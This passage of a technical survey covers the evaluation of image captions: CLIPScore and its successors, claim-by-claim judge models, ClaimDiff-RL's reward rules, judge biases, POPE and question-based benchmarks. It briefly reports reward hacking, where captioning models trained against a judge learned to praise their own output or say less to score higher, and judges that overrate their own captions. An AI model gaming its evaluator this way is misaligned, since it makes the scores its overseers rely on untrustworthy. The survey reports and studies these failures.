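| RefCLIPScore | 0.530 | 0.554 | 91.0% | 92.6% |

CLIPScore correlated more strongly with the human ratings than any of the n-gram metrics did, even though those metrics had four or five reference captions per image. On FOIL, CLIPScore did better than CIDEr with one reference caption but worse than CIDEr with four.

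These results could be misleading if CLIP had seen the test images during training. To check, Hessel and colleagues collected 250 personal photographs never posted online and captioned them with two systems. In 86% of cases, CLIPScore gave the higher score to the caption that most raters considered more accurate. Always picking the shorter caption would have matched the raters in 72%.

CLIPScore also did fairly well on alt text from Twitter. Its scores correlated with ratings by sighted accessibility experts at a tau of 0.484, compared with 0.25 for text length alone. It did poorly on news captions, agreeing with people's choice between two captions only 65% of the time. METEOR, which had the published caption as a reference, agreed with people 93% of the time. News captions often include names and occasions that can't be verified from the picture.

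### Ahmadi and Agrawal's robustness tests

*An Examination of the Robustness of Reference-Free Image Captioning Evaluation Metrics* (Ahmadi and Agrawal, 2023) tested CLIPScore on captions that share most of their words but differ in whether they are true. It also tested PAC-S, a fine-tuned variant of CLIPScore, and UMIC, which uses a different image-text model trained to separate reference captions from deliberately damaged ones.

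The caption pairs are built from VQAv2, a dataset of photographs with questions and human answers. A model called ALBEF answered the questions. Wherever its answer matched none of the human ones, a language model turned the question into two captions, one with the human answer and one with ALBEF's. This produced 38,383 pairs, not counting yes-or-no questions. The errors resemble those of real captioning models. Given a photograph of a red car and a person in yellow trousers, for example, ALBEF might say that the trousers are red.

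CLIPScore failed to rank the correct caption higher in 46.3% of pairs, UMIC in 46.0% and PAC-S in 46.8%. Random guessing would fail in 50%. When five people judged each of 2,000 pairs, their majority choice was wrong in 15.4%. Some of these failures come from faulty data, since 10 of 100 sampled ALBEF answers marked as wrong were right. The faulty data affects both people and metrics, so it can't explain the gap between their failure rates.

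**Plausibility.** In the next experiment, Ahmadi and Agrawal replaced the correct answer with a plausible wrong one, the name of an object in the image, or a random answer. One photograph gave these results, with scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

| Caption | CLIPScore | UMIC |
|---|---|---|
| The color of the grass is brown. (correct) | 0.405 | 0.475 |
| The color of the grass is green, white. | 0.440 | 0.197 |
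| The color of the grass is giraffe. | 0.736 | 0.384 |
| The color of the grass is grill. | 0.367 | 0.147 |

CLIPScore gives the nonsensical giraffe caption by far the highest score, presumably because the photograph contains a giraffe. The averages over 23,841 such sets show the same tendency on a smaller scale. Captions with a visible object in the wrong place averaged 0.526, correct captions 0.501, plausible wrong answers 0.474 and random ones 0.458.

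**Number and size of objects.** CLIPScore also rises as a caption names more of the objects in the image. True captions that named one object, such as "There is a person", averaged 0.449, compared with 0.512 for two objects and 0.561 for three. Rewarding fuller captions is reasonable, but it means that an extra true object can offset a false claim elsewhere. Large objects raise the score more than small ones. In one photograph, "There is a pizza" scored 0.632 and "There is a knife" scored 0.460. Mentioning the small notice that the bus stop is closed would probably add little.

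**Negation and sentence structure.** The last tests compared correct captions with negated versions and with versions whose words were in random order. The table shows how often each metric failed to rank the correct caption higher.

| Change to the caption | Pairs | CLIPScore | PAC-S | UMIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer from ALBEF | 38,383 | 46% | 47% | 46% |
| Negation | 80,530 | 41% | 42% | 44% |
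| Shuffled words | 214,354 | 34% | 43% | 9% |

UMIC's damaged examples included ungrammatical captions, which probably explains why it did so much better on shuffled words. CLIPScore depended more on the number of objects named than on grammar. Shuffled captions that named three objects averaged 0.540, more than well-formed captions that named two.

*A Diagnostic Framework for Auditing Reference-Free Vision-Language Metrics* (Charles, Panda and colleagues, 2025) found similar weaknesses in CLIPScore and PAC-S on 5,000 COCO images. Both metrics responded weakly to word order and negated spatial relations, and tended to score longer captions higher. The study also inserted cultural adjectives into otherwise identical captions, as in "There is an African chair". Both metrics scored captions with "African" or "Arabian" about 5% lower. Some of that drop may be correct if few of the objects came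 from those regions, but a photograph of a chair rarely shows where it was made.

### Why both results can hold

A metric can correlate well with human ratings and still perform close to chance on small errors, because most rating datasets contain many large errors. Ahmadi and Agrawal measured the word overlap between correct and incorrect captions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap averaged 0.22 in the Composite dataset and 0.73 in their own pairs.

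Hessel and colleagues tested CLIPScore on Pascal-50S, a set of caption pairs with human preferences. CLIPScore agreed with the raters in 99.3% of pairs when one of two human-written captions was wrong for the image, but in only 56.5% when both were correct. An overall score combines easy and hard pairs like these. Suppose a metric orders 85% of the easy pairs and 54% of the hard ones correctly, and 70% of all pairs are easy. It then orders about 76% of all pairs correctly, which gives a tau of 0.51. CLIPScore achieved the same tau on Flickr8K-Expert, and a developer could not tell from that figure how well it ordered the hard pairs.

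FOIL does use small changes, but they are of a kind that suits CLIP. The false noun names an object that is absent from the photograph, and matching images with the names of objects is what CLIP's training mostly rewards. Ahmadi and Agrawal's captions often contain errors of other kinds. Their average CLIPScores for different types of question show which errors the metric can pick up:

| Question behind the caption | Correct captions | Incorrect captions |
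|---|---|---|
| What sport | 0.584 | 0.480 |
| What animal | 0.544 | 0.436 |
| What color | 0.466 | 0.454 |
| How many | 0.468 | 0.475 |
| What time | 0.405 | 0.469 |

The correct and incorrect captions in this comparison belong to different images, so small differences in score mean little, but the overall pattern is clear. A wrong sport or animal lowers the score considerably, a wrong colour barely lowers it, and a wrong number or time does not lower it. A high FOIL score is therefore good evidence that a metric detects false objects, but little evidence that it detects errors in the numbers, colours and positions that make up much of a detailed description.

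### PAC-S, DENEB and RIGEL

PAC-S keeps CLIPScore's method but fine-tunes CLIP on cleaner image-caption pairs, including generated ones. Its accuracy on FOIL is 89.9%, compared with 87.2% for CLIPScore. In the survey by Sarto and colleagues, replacing CLIP with a larger version raised CLIPScore's accuracy to 90.9%, a bigger gain than from fine-tuning. Higher accuracy on FOIL doesn't mean a metric detects subtler errors better, since PAC-S did no better than CLIPScore on Ahmadi and Agrawal's pairs.

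In *Deneb*, Matsuda, Wada and Sugiura (2024) trained a metric of the same name on human ratings. They collected ratings from 805 people of captions for 32,978 images. The metric computes vectors for the image, the caption and the reference captions, then multiplies and subtracts these vectors number by number to represent where they agree and differ. Another network takes all the comparisons together as input and predicts the human rating, whereas RefCLIPScore uses only the closest reference.

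Processing the references together mattered less than the rest of the design. Scoring each reference separately and combining the results lowered FOIL accuracy with one reference by only one percentage point. The training on ratings does help with some blatant errors. For a photograph of three traffic signs, people rated "a man sitting on a stop sign on a street corner" 0, while DENEB scored it 0.023 and RefCLIPScore 0.442. DENEB is weaker on omissions. It scored "a cat on a fence" 0.691, while people rated it 0.25 because it lacked detail.

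*RIGEL* (Koyama, Matsuda and colleagues, 2026) replaced CLIP with a small vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-2B. The model processes the image and caption together, so it can relate individual words to parts of the image before scoring. The team first trained a small output layer to predict ratings from 1 to 5, then fine-tuned the model on human ratings. The new layer helped little on Flickr8K-Expert, where the fine-tuned model reached a tau of 0.599 with it and 0.594 with the ordinary output layer.

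| FOIL accuracy | No references | One reference | Four references |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore and RefCLIPScore | 87.2% | 91.0% | 92.6% |
| PAC-S and RefPAC-S | 89.9% | 93.7% | 94.9% |
| DENEB | not applicable | 95.1% | 96.1% |
| RIGEL | 98.7% | 99.1% | 99.2% |

FOIL is too easy a test to distinguish between the best metrics, which score 99% on it. Agreement with human ratings leaves more room for improvement. Without reference captions, RIGEL's tau on Flickr8K-Expert is 0.599, compared with 0.512 for CLIPScore. But Koyama and colleagues point out that most of the standard benchmarks contain short captions, while current models usually write long ones.

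### Long descriptions by current models

In a survey, Sarto and colleagues scored short and long captions that several vision-language models had written for COCO images. CIDEr scores fell sharply on the long captions, but the similarity scores barely changed. When the average length of IDEFICS-3's captions rose from 14 to 124 words, their CLIPScore fell from 0.801 to 0.777, and their score on PAC-S++, an updated version of PAC-S, fell from 0.710 to 0.697. The survey concludes that the learned metrics remain reliable for long captions.

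The evidence does not fully support that conclusion, because the survey did not collect human ratings of these captions, and a score can stay steady without reflecting quality. LLaVA-1.5's 50-word descriptions received a CLIPScore of 0.813, higher than the 0.782 for human-written captions. Yet in a similar test with CHAIR, nearly half of LLaVA-1.5's detailed descriptions contained a hallucinated object.

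Studies that did use human ratings found much weaker results. *SPECS* reports correlations with those ratings for 100 images, each with five long captions by different models. CLIPScore had a tau of 0.17 and PAC-S 0.11, both lower than BLEU-4's 0.27.

*VELA* (Matsuda, Wada and colleagues, 2025) collected 32,246 ratings of descriptions that averaged more than 100 words. Raters separately scored descriptiveness (how much of the image's detail the text covers) and relevance (how free the text is of wrong objects, attributes and relations). These correspond roughly to coverage and precision. The table gives Kendall's tau on the study's two test sets, A and B.

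| Scorer | Relevance, A | Relevance, B | Descriptiveness, A | Descriptiveness, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.024 | −0.101 | 0.286 | 0.320 |
| CLIPScore | 0.186 | 0.225 | 0.245 | 0.273 |
| PAC-S | 0.147 | 0.257 | 0.248 | 0.276 |
| DENEB | 0.184 | 0.357 | 0.103 | 0.313 |
| GPT-4o as a judge, no references | 0.368 | 0.373 | 0.541 | 0.436 |
| VELA | 0.400 | 0.523 | 0.564 | 0.540 |
| Individual people | 0.466 | 0.526 | 0.561 | 0.489 |

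BLEU scores rose with descriptiveness but were almost unrelated to relevance. This may be why BLEU-4 beat CLIPScore in *SPECS*, since a metric that rewards detail can agree with a single overall rating even if it cannot detect errors. CLIPScore and PAC-S did respond to errors, but only weakly.

One workaround for the 77-token limit is to score each sentence separately and average the results. This raised CLIPScore's tau for relevance from 0.225 to 0.275 on set B but lowered it from 0.186 to 0.115 on set A, where the tau for descriptiveness also fell, to −0.086. Adding another accurate sentence to a description does not raise the average, and may lower it if the sentence is about something small.

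VELA, the study's own metric, combines a version of CLIP that accepts longer texts with a language model that compares the description with human-written references. It did almost as well as individual people on relevance, although it had the advantage of training on ratings from the same collection. Most of its ability to detect errors came from the references. Its tau for relevance was 0.358 on set A and 0.495 on set B without the image, but only 0.119 and 0.288 without the references. VELA is therefore much less useful to a developer without detailed human descriptions to compare with.

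*SPECS* proposes a metric that needs no references. It fine-tunes a CLIP model with a 248-token limit so that adding a true detail to a caption raises the score and adding a false one lowers it. After fine-tuning, true details raised the score in 95% of cases and false ones lowered it in 90%, compared with 63% and 68% for the original CLIP. On the 100 images with human ratings, tau rose to 0.41. However, the false details came from captions of other images, so most were easy to reject. On ARO's test of which attribute belongs to which object, the fine-tuned model chose correctly in only 69% of cases. *SPECS* recommends its metric for long captions and ordinary CLIP for those under 60 tokens.

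NegCLIP did far better than that on ARO's attribute test, at 81%, but its tau with the ratings of long captions was 0.06. Sensitivity to swapped words is evidently not enough for scoring long descriptions. DCScore had the highest tau in the comparison, 0.53. It uses GPT-4o to split a description into small units of information and check them separately.

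## Checking a description claim by claim

DCScore belongs to a group of metrics that split a description into claims and check each one. In most of them, a language model writes out the claims, a judge model compares each claim with the image and labels it, and a program counts the labels. Unlike CHAIR, these metrics have no fixed vocabulary, so they can check colours, numbers, positions and written text as well as objects. They also produce a list of individual errors that a developer can inspect.

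### FaithScore and the basic procedure

*FaithScore* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early metric of this kind. It covers whole answers, whereas most tests of the time, such as POPE with its yes-or-no questions, covered only the presence of objects. ChatGPT first selects the parts of an answer that describe the image, leaving out opinions and background knowledge. It then splits these parts into claims about objects, relations, colours, counts and other details. A second model checks whether the image supports each claim, and the score is the share of supported claims.

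Each step can introduce errors. ChatGPT correctly classified 91% of the parts as descriptive or not, based on human annotations. Jing and colleagues tried seven models for the final step. The best judged 85% of claims correctly and the worst 67%.

Newer prompts are stricter. The prompt in *IntroConformal* (2026) requires one fact per claim, with no pronouns and no added inferences. The model must also leave out evaluative remarks such as "a serene backdrop" and restate hedged claims as plain assertions. For the checking step, *Atomic Visual Entailment* (2026) uses three labels: the image supports the claim, contradicts it, or does not provide enough evidence either way.

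Suppose that the umbrella at the bus stop is black, and a model writes: "Three people wait in the rain at a green shelter, and one holds what appears to be a red umbrella. The sign shows route 41, and a bicycle belonging to one of them leans against the shelter. It is a gloomy scene." The last sentence is evaluative, so the splitter drops it. The other two yield eight claims:

| Claim | Label |
|---|---|
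| Three people are waiting. | Supported |
| It is raining. | Supported |
| The shelter is green. | Supported |
| One of the people is holding an umbrella. | Supported |
| The umbrella is red. | Contradicted |
| The sign shows route 41. | Contradicted |
| A bicycle leans against the shelter. | Supported |
| The bicycle belongs to one of the people. | Undecidable |

FaithScore gives credit only for supported claims, so the caption would score 5/8, or 62.5%. Leaving out the undecidable claim would raise precision to 5/7 (71%), and accepting it would raise it to 6/8 (75%). FaithScore also has a sentence-level version, which splits the text at punctuation marks and measures the share of descriptive parts without a hallucination. Only the first of the four parts here is free of hallucinations, so that score is 25%. *Atomic Visual Entailment* uses an even stricter rule, which labels the whole text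 as contradicted if one important claim is contradicted.

Rewriting "appears to be a red umbrella" as "the umbrella is red" ensures that hedged errors are counted, but it also means that a cautious mistake counts as much as a confident one. Splitting a description into separate claims can also lose meaning that depends on several facts together, especially in descriptions of charts.

Judge models also need a rule for inferences. *BalCapRL* relaxes the pointing test it uses in training when it evaluates captions, so that it also accepts claims justified by visible evidence. For example, it accepts "The man is likely a chef" if he wears a chef's hat and apron, but it rejects "They are a family" unless the evidence is unusually strong.

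### ClaimDiff-RL's counting rule

To find omissions as well, *ClaimDiff-RL* adds a reference caption. Its test set contains 160 images with human-written captions. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the judge model, compares the generated caption with the reference and sorts the differences into three kinds:

- contradiction: the generated caption conflicts with the reference;
- extra information: the generated caption makes a claim that the reference does not mention;
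- missing fact: the reference contains a fact that the generated caption leaves out.

The judge then checks every contradiction and every piece of extra information against the image, and a program applies a fixed rule:

| Difference | Image supports the generated claim | Image contradicts it | Image does not settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | Not an error | Hallucination | Not an error |
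| Extra information | Not an error | Hallucination | Not an error |
| Missing fact | Omission | Omission | Omission |

Suppose the reference for the bus stop is "Three people wait in the rain at a green shelter for the number 14. A notice announces that the stop is closed." The caption's route 41 contradicts the reference, and the image shows that it is wrong, so it counts as a hallucination. The umbrella, its colour, the bicycle and the bicycle's owner are extra information, but only the colour counts as a hallucination. The caption omits the closure notice, which is a missing fact. In total, the caption has two hallucinations and one omission.

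Mentioning the bicycle doesn't lower the caption's score, because the evaluator judges each claim against the image and uses the reference only as a guide to what to check. If every addition counted as an error, a model could improve its score by leaving out accurate details that the reference's author happened not to mention. Judging claims against the image also avoids penalizing a caption that correctly contradicts a mistaken reference.

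The claim about the bicycle's owner does not count as a hallucination because it cannot be checked against the photograph. Some ambiguous claims will be false, so the hallucination count tends to be too low. It can still be too high if the judge marks true claims as false.

### Training against claim differences

*ClaimDiff-RL* also uses claim differences to train a captioning model. The team first fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-32B on Gemini's captions for two million images. The model then wrote eight captions for each of 10,000 images, and training made the higher-scoring ones more likely. Gemini was again the judge, and it also wrote the reference captions.

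For each difference, the judge decides which caption is wrong and how serious the error is. False claims get the largest weight (1.6 by default), omissions a smaller one (1.25) and faults of style the smallest (1). Let D be the number of differences, W the largest weight, and E the sum of the weights of a caption's errors. The study tests two rewards:

relative reward = ½ − ½ × (E of the generated caption − E of the reference) ÷ (W × D)

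actor-only reward = 1 − E of the generated caption ÷ (W × D)

The "actor" is the captioning model. Suppose there are five differences, the generated caption has one false claim and one omission, and the reference has one omission. The generated caption's errors add up to 2.85 and the reference's to 1.25, so the relative reward is 0.40 and the actor-only reward is 0.64. The relative reward also encourages fuller captions. It rises when the generated caption includes a correct detail that the reference lacks, because the judge can count the missing detail as an error in the reference.

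For comparison, the team trained other versions on a single overall score from 0 to 10. Hallucinations fell quickly, but these models left out more facts and wrote much shorter captions, especially when the judge had no reference. They could raise their score by saying less, whereas training on CIDEr had rewarded models for guessing at objects. The actor-only reward steadily reduced hallucinations without a large increase in missing facts. The relative reward kept missing facts low and produced the longest captions.

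The weights let a developer choose between the two faults. For the relative reward, the averages per caption were:

| Weights (style, omission, false claim) | Hallucinations | Missing facts |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 2.18 | 0.49 |
| 1, 1.25, 1.6 | 1.60 | 0.76 |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1.32 | 0.92 |

No setting was best on both measures. A further penalty discouraged vague wording, such as "possibly" or "red or orange", by cutting the reward about 10% for each hedge beyond roughly one per 90 words. It reduced hedges from 1.75 to 0.89 per hundred words, and the resulting model averaged 1.52 hallucinations and 0.80 missing facts per caption.

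Results on CAPability, a separate captioning benchmark, support the finding about overall scores. The average score was 69.5 before this training. It rose to 71.5 with the relative reward and was nearly unchanged at 69.3 with the actor-only reward. It fell to 67.9 with overall scoring, and to 65.8 with overall scoring when the judge had no reference. The score for the number of objects rose from 44.1 to 49.8 with the relative reward, but fell to 31.1 with overall scoring and no reference.

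### Checks on the ClaimDiff-RL judge

Gemini both supplied the reward and counted the errors afterwards, so the captioning model may have learned to score well with Gemini in particular. Three human experts checked about 300 of Gemini's labels and found 87% correct. They checked only errors that Gemini had listed, so the figure doesn't measure how many it missed.

Another experiment suggests that it overlooked many. When Gemini checked the same model's captions without the human-written references, it found 0.97 hallucinations and 0.44 missing facts per caption, down from 1.52 and 0.80 with them. *ClaimDiff-RL* attributes the drop to the lack of a reference to indicate what to check. But the prompts differed in other ways too. For example, the prompt without a reference included an instruction to ignore missing background details, which probably explains part of the drop in missing facts.

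The team also compared Gemini's counts with GPT-5.2's using Spearman's correlation, which measures how similarly two sets of scores rank the same items. With references, the correlation was 0.54 for hallucinations and 0.33 for missing facts. Without references, it fell to 0.38 and 0.28. The two judges' caption rankings therefore match only moderately for hallucinations, and less for missing facts.

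Agreement on hallucinations was also lower for the models trained with claim differences (0.45 and 0.46) than for the model before that training (0.65). *ClaimDiff-RL* suggests that the remaining errors are subtler and harder to judge. Alternatively, training may have removed the errors that Gemini detects and left some that only GPT-5.2 detects. More human checks of the trained models' captions could distinguish between these explanations.

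### A claim judge against word overlap

A June 2026 audit in *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* shows how much the choice of method can matter. It measured the precision of 14 small vision-language models in two ways, using 4,870 images from DetailCaps, a benchmark with three reference captions per image. The first measure was the share of a caption's content words that appeared in any of the references. For the second, Claude Haiku 4.5 split each caption into claims and used the references to label each claim as supported, unsupported or unverifiable. The team excluded unverifiable claims from the precision calculation.

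The models' rankings by word overlap and by the claim judge were almost unrelated, with a Spearman correlation of −0.02. Qwen3.5-4B ranked last by word overlap, with a precision of 0.313, and first by the claim judge, with 0.879.

Caption length explains most of the disagreement. Qwen3.5-4B's captions averaged 5,229 characters and included reasoning text such as "Identify the main subject". Words like "identify" and "subject" rarely occur in references, so the overlap method counted them as errors, while the claim judge ignored them because they don't describe the image. Qwen3.5-4B's captions were seven times as long as InternVL3.5-4B's, which averaged 752 characters, but contained only about 1.35 times as many claims (18 against 13.3). This ratio comes from one model that writes out its reasoning, so it would not apply to long captions in general.

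Before the full run, the team checked 200 of the judge's responses by hand against the images. The judge caught wrong identifications, misread text and false attributes, and it usually set subjective remarks aside correctly. It rarely split claims too finely, and the team found about one minor case where it invented a claim. Most of these findings are qualitative, so they do not give an error rate that can be compared with Gemini's 13%.

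The judge never received the images, so its precision measures agreement with the references. In one example, it marked a wooden beam beside some graffiti as unsupported because no reference mentioned a beam. The rule in *ClaimDiff-RL* would have required the judge to check the image first.

The audit also compared two models that differed only in their training data. The one trained on more concise data wrote captions that were 59% shorter and contained 1.98 hallucinated mentions on average, compared with 2.45. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* describes their error rates per character as similar, but its figures imply about 2.0 per thousand characters for the concise model and 1.0 for the other. The concise model's rate is higher because it makes more claims in the same space, not because it is less faithful. Its precision was slightly higher, at 0.833 against 0.815. The hallucination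 counts and precision scores imply roughly 12 checked claims per caption for the concise model and 13 for the other, so most of the extra text in the longer captions added no claims.

### Preference for longer and more detailed text

Judge models tend to reward detail even when it is wrong. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) tested them on pairs of answers to questions about images, where people had already chosen the better answer. GPT-4o agreed with people 85.3% of the time when they preferred the more informative answer, but only 26.3% of the time when they preferred the less informative one. GPT-4o had also decided which answers were more informative, which may have widened its 59-point gap, but Gemini 2.5 Flash also had a gap, of 40.6 points.

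Length was only part of the cause, since GPT-4o's gap was still 44.6 points among pairs of similar length. *Judging the Judges* (2026), a study of judge models for text, measured how they responded to expanded answers. Positive scores mean a preference for the longer version. Llama 3.3-70B scored 0.44 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.40, but GPT-4o scored −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 −0.12. GPT-4o apparently does not reward padding, although it does reward specific details that may be false.

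Zou and colleagues tried two remedies. In the first, the judge answers the question itself and then compares both candidates with its own answer. In the second, called BIRCH, it corrects both candidates against the image, merges them into one text and compares the originals with that. The table gives GPT-4o's agreement with people:

| Method | All pairs | People preferred the more informative answer | People preferred the less informative answer |
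|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary judging | 66.5% | 85.3% | 26.3% |
| Own answer first | 65.1% | 80.7% | 31.8% |
| BIRCH | 75.8% | 90.1% | 45.3% |

The first method made the judge reject correct details that were missing from its own answer. BIRCH avoids this because its merged text keeps the accurate details from both candidates. However, BIRCH roughly doubles the running time, and GPT-4o still chose wrongly in more than half of the pairs where the less informative answer was better.

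Training can exploit a judge's weaknesses much further. Huang, Salekin and colleagues (2026), in *RubiCap*, trained captioning models on overall scores from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which compared each caption with a reference. The smaller models learned to praise their own output instead of describing the image, and the judge rewarded them for it. When GPT-4.1 compared captions on one dataset, the trained 3-billion-parameter model beat its untrained version only 7.8% of the time. To fix this, *RubiCap* replaced the overall score with pass-or-fail criteria written for each image. With these criteria, a 7-billion-parameter model's win rate against its untrained version rose from the 50% baseline to about 71%.

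### Preference for related models

Judge models also rate their own captions too highly. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write one-sentence captions for 4,500 images and then score all 54,000 captions, with and without human-written references.

A model might rate its own captions highly because they are good. To separate this from bias, the team adjusted for how harsh each judge was and how widely its scores varied, then compared each model's rating of its own captions with the other models' ratings of them. The self-preference score is the number of standard deviations by which a judge's rating of its own captions exceeds the average judge's rating of them. It was positive for all 12 models in both settings. The last column below shows how a combination of five judges, described later, rated the same captions without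 references.

| Model | Self-preference with references | Self-preference without references | Combined judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.55 | 1.08 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.49 | 1.12 | 0.67 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 1.19 | 1.83 | −0.90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.64 | 1.84 | 0.18 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 3.02 | 3.03 | 0.34 |

These scores show how unusual a judge's rating is, but not how many points it adds. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro described wood as beehives and added a beekeeper who was not there. It gave this caption a perfect 1.0, compared with an average of 0.76 for its own captions. Most other judges scored the caption below their averages.

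A judge may not be independent of the model it scores, even if the two have different names. LLaVA-1.5 overrated the captions of two later LLaVA models, which inherited parts of its training, and models built on Qwen tended to overrate each other. The pattern may be weaker for text, where *Judging the Judges* found that judges did not consistently favor models from their own family.

Koyama and colleagues reduced the bias with a weighted combination of scores from GPT-4o, InternVL2.5-8B, Eagle2-9B, LLaVA-OneVision-7B and DeepSeek-VL2. The combined score agreed with human ratings about as well as GPT-4o's did on one dataset (a Kendall's tau of 0.564 against 0.561) and slightly less well on Flickr8K-Expert (0.590 against 0.615). The main drawback is that every caption requires running five models.

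### Misreading or ignoring the image

The judge makes some errors because it cannot make out a detail, such as small text or a distant object. In other cases, it barely uses the image. When Zou and colleagues removed the images from their test, GPT-4o's accuracy fell only from 66.5% to 65.5% on one benchmark and from 61.1% to 57.9% on another. Yet the same judges often answered the underlying questions correctly when asked directly, which is a reason to ask a judge about one claim at a time. The study did not test single claims, however.

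*MM-JudgeBias* (2026), a benchmark for AI judges that accept images, includes a test of whether adding an irrelevant image to a text-only task changes the judgment. It uses a blank image as a control.

Developers can also train judges to notice small visual errors. In *Perturb, Repair, Verify* (Huang, Du and Snoek, 2026), a single model inserts an error into a caption, checks the altered caption against the image and gives feedback, then repairs the caption and checks it again. This training helped models of several sizes and families detect fine-grained mismatches, but its effects on broader visual tasks were limited and varied between benchmarks.

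### References written by similar models

A judge that compares a caption with a reference may never check a detail that both get wrong. This is a particular risk in the training stage of *ClaimDiff-RL*, because Gemini wrote the references and the captioning model had learned from Gemini's captions. If Gemini misread a sign and the captioning model had learned to make the same mistake, the judge would have no difference to check.

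Huang and colleagues tried to limit such errors in *RubiCap* by collecting captions from five models of different families. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes the scoring criteria and accepts a detail only if at least three of the five captions include it, without being shown which model wrote which caption. This filters out one model's mistakes but not those that most of the models share. Gemini 2.5 Pro also wrote one of the five captions.

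Using human-written references avoids copying a model's mistakes, but it does not reliably make the judge impartial. In the study by Koyama and colleagues, this roughly halved GPT-4o's self-preference score but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 1.84 to 2.64.

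## Counting errors and omissions separately: CapProbe and CAPEval

Claim-by-claim checking finds omissions only if a reference caption supplies the missing facts. The alternative is a fixed checklist of questions about each picture. An evaluator can put the questions to the vision-language model while it sees the picture, which tests what the model can recognize, or to a judge model that sees only the description, which tests what the description conveys.

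### POPE: questions to the model

POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) puts its questions to the vision-language model. Li, Du and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* because CHAIR scores depended heavily on the prompt. When they asked the model LLaVA for a short caption, 32.7% of its captions contained a hallucinated object, compared with 62.7% when they asked for a brief description.

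POPE does without captions. It uses 500 COCO photographs and asks six questions about each, such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Three questions concern objects that COCO's annotators labelled, so the correct answer is yes. The other three concern absent objects, which POPE selects in one of three ways:

- random: any absent objects;
- popular: the absent objects that are most common in the dataset;
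- adversarial: the absent objects that most often appear alongside the objects in the photograph.

The main score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall for the "yes" answers. The best of the five models, InstructBLIP, scored 89.3 with random objects and 78.5 with adversarial ones, which suggests that models partly guess from which objects usually appear together. Three of the others answered yes to more than 95% of the questions. A model that always answers yes has a recall of 100% and a precision of 50%, which gives an F1 of 66.7, so LLaVA's adversarial score of 67.0 is barely better than always answering yes.

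Li and colleagues also found that POPE scores depended less on the wording of the prompt than CHAIR scores did. Across four prompts, LLaVA's F1 stayed between 66.7 and 68.7, while its CHAIRi ranged from 10.5% to 18.8%. But LLaVA was a poor choice for this test, because a model that says yes to almost everything will score about 66.7 however the question is phrased.

POPE's larger limitation is that it never examines a description. A model could answer all six questions correctly and still describe a dog that is not in the image. Li and colleagues anticipated this concern and compared two models' answers with their captions. InstructBLIP's captions mentioned none of the 1,303 objects for which it answered "no", and MiniGPT-4's mentioned five of 1,445. However, most absent objects would never come up in a caption anyway, especially in InstructBLIP's, which averaged about eight words elsewhere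 in the study.

Starting from the objects that a model did hallucinate is more informative. *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) did this with LLaVA-1.5's captions for 500 COCO images. In one caption, the model described a clock on the wall, but when asked whether the image contained a clock, it correctly answered no. The team asked the model about every hallucinated object and deleted those for which it answered no. This reduced the share of captions with a hallucinated object from 49.0% to 36.0%, and the share of object mentions that were hallucinated from 14.3% to 9.3%. These figures imply that the model answered no for roughly two in five of the objects it had hallucinated. *THRONE* (2024), a benchmark for hallucinations in free-form descriptions, also reports that direct questions and open requests for a description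 produce different hallucinations.

POPE's labels have errors too. For *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people relabel all 500 images. Of the questions originally labeled "yes", 9.3% had the wrong answer and 13.8% were ambiguous. In one case, a mouse and keyboard were labeled "laptop". Of the questions originally labeled "no", only 1.7% had the wrong answer and 4.3% were ambiguous.

This imbalance had favoured models that often answer yes. After the correction, InternVL2.5-26B, which answered yes 54% of the time, fell from first to tenth of 17 models, while InternVL2.5-78B, which answered yes 44% of the time, rose from twelfth to second. Even with correct labels, many models get more than 90% of both kinds of question right, so Neuhaus and Hein recommend adding harder tests.

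### CaptionQA: questions to a judge that sees only the caption

An evaluator can test the description itself by hiding the picture from the judge and having it answer each question from the caption alone. The judge should answer correctly if the caption contains the right information, answer wrongly if the caption is false on that point, and decline to answer if the caption doesn't mention it.

*CaptionQA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is a large test of this kind, with 33,027 multiple-choice questions about 657 images. The images include photographs, documents, shopping pages and scenes a robot might encounter. AI models wrote the questions, and the team discarded those that a text-only model could answer without the caption. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, can choose "Cannot answer from the caption" on every question except yes-or-no ones.

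A correct answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0. If the judge declines to answer, the score is 1/K + 0.05, where K is the number of ordinary options. With four options, that is 0.30, slightly more than the 0.25 that random guessing earns on average. The rule penalises a false detail more than a missing one, but only mildly. A captioning model that is unsure of a detail still raises its expected score by guessing if its guess has more than a 30% chance of being right.

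Strong proprietary models scored 9.2% to 16.4% lower when the judge answered from their captions than when the models answered from the images. Models about equally good at standard questions about images, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and LLaVA-OneVision-7B, differed by up to 32% when the judge had only their captions. This is further evidence that a model's accuracy on questions about images is a poor guide to the quality of its descriptions.

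Some of the errors come from the judge. When Yang and colleagues gave candidate judges no caption, Qwen2.5-72B declined to answer about 93% of the time and chose an answer without evidence in the other cases.

### CapProbe: more questions and separate scores

Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CapProbe*, increased the number of questions per image to 74 and scored errors and omissions separately. They constructed the benchmark in four steps:

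1. Segmentation programs divide each of 346 images into regions, including background areas such as sky or walls. There are 1,868 regions in total.
2. Gemini 3.1 Pro writes a structured description of each region, covering its position, appearance, text, materials and interactions.
3. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 write multiple-choice questions about each region, and a program removes near-duplicates.
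4. Three annotators check the questions against the images and correct or delete faulty ones, leaving 25,650.

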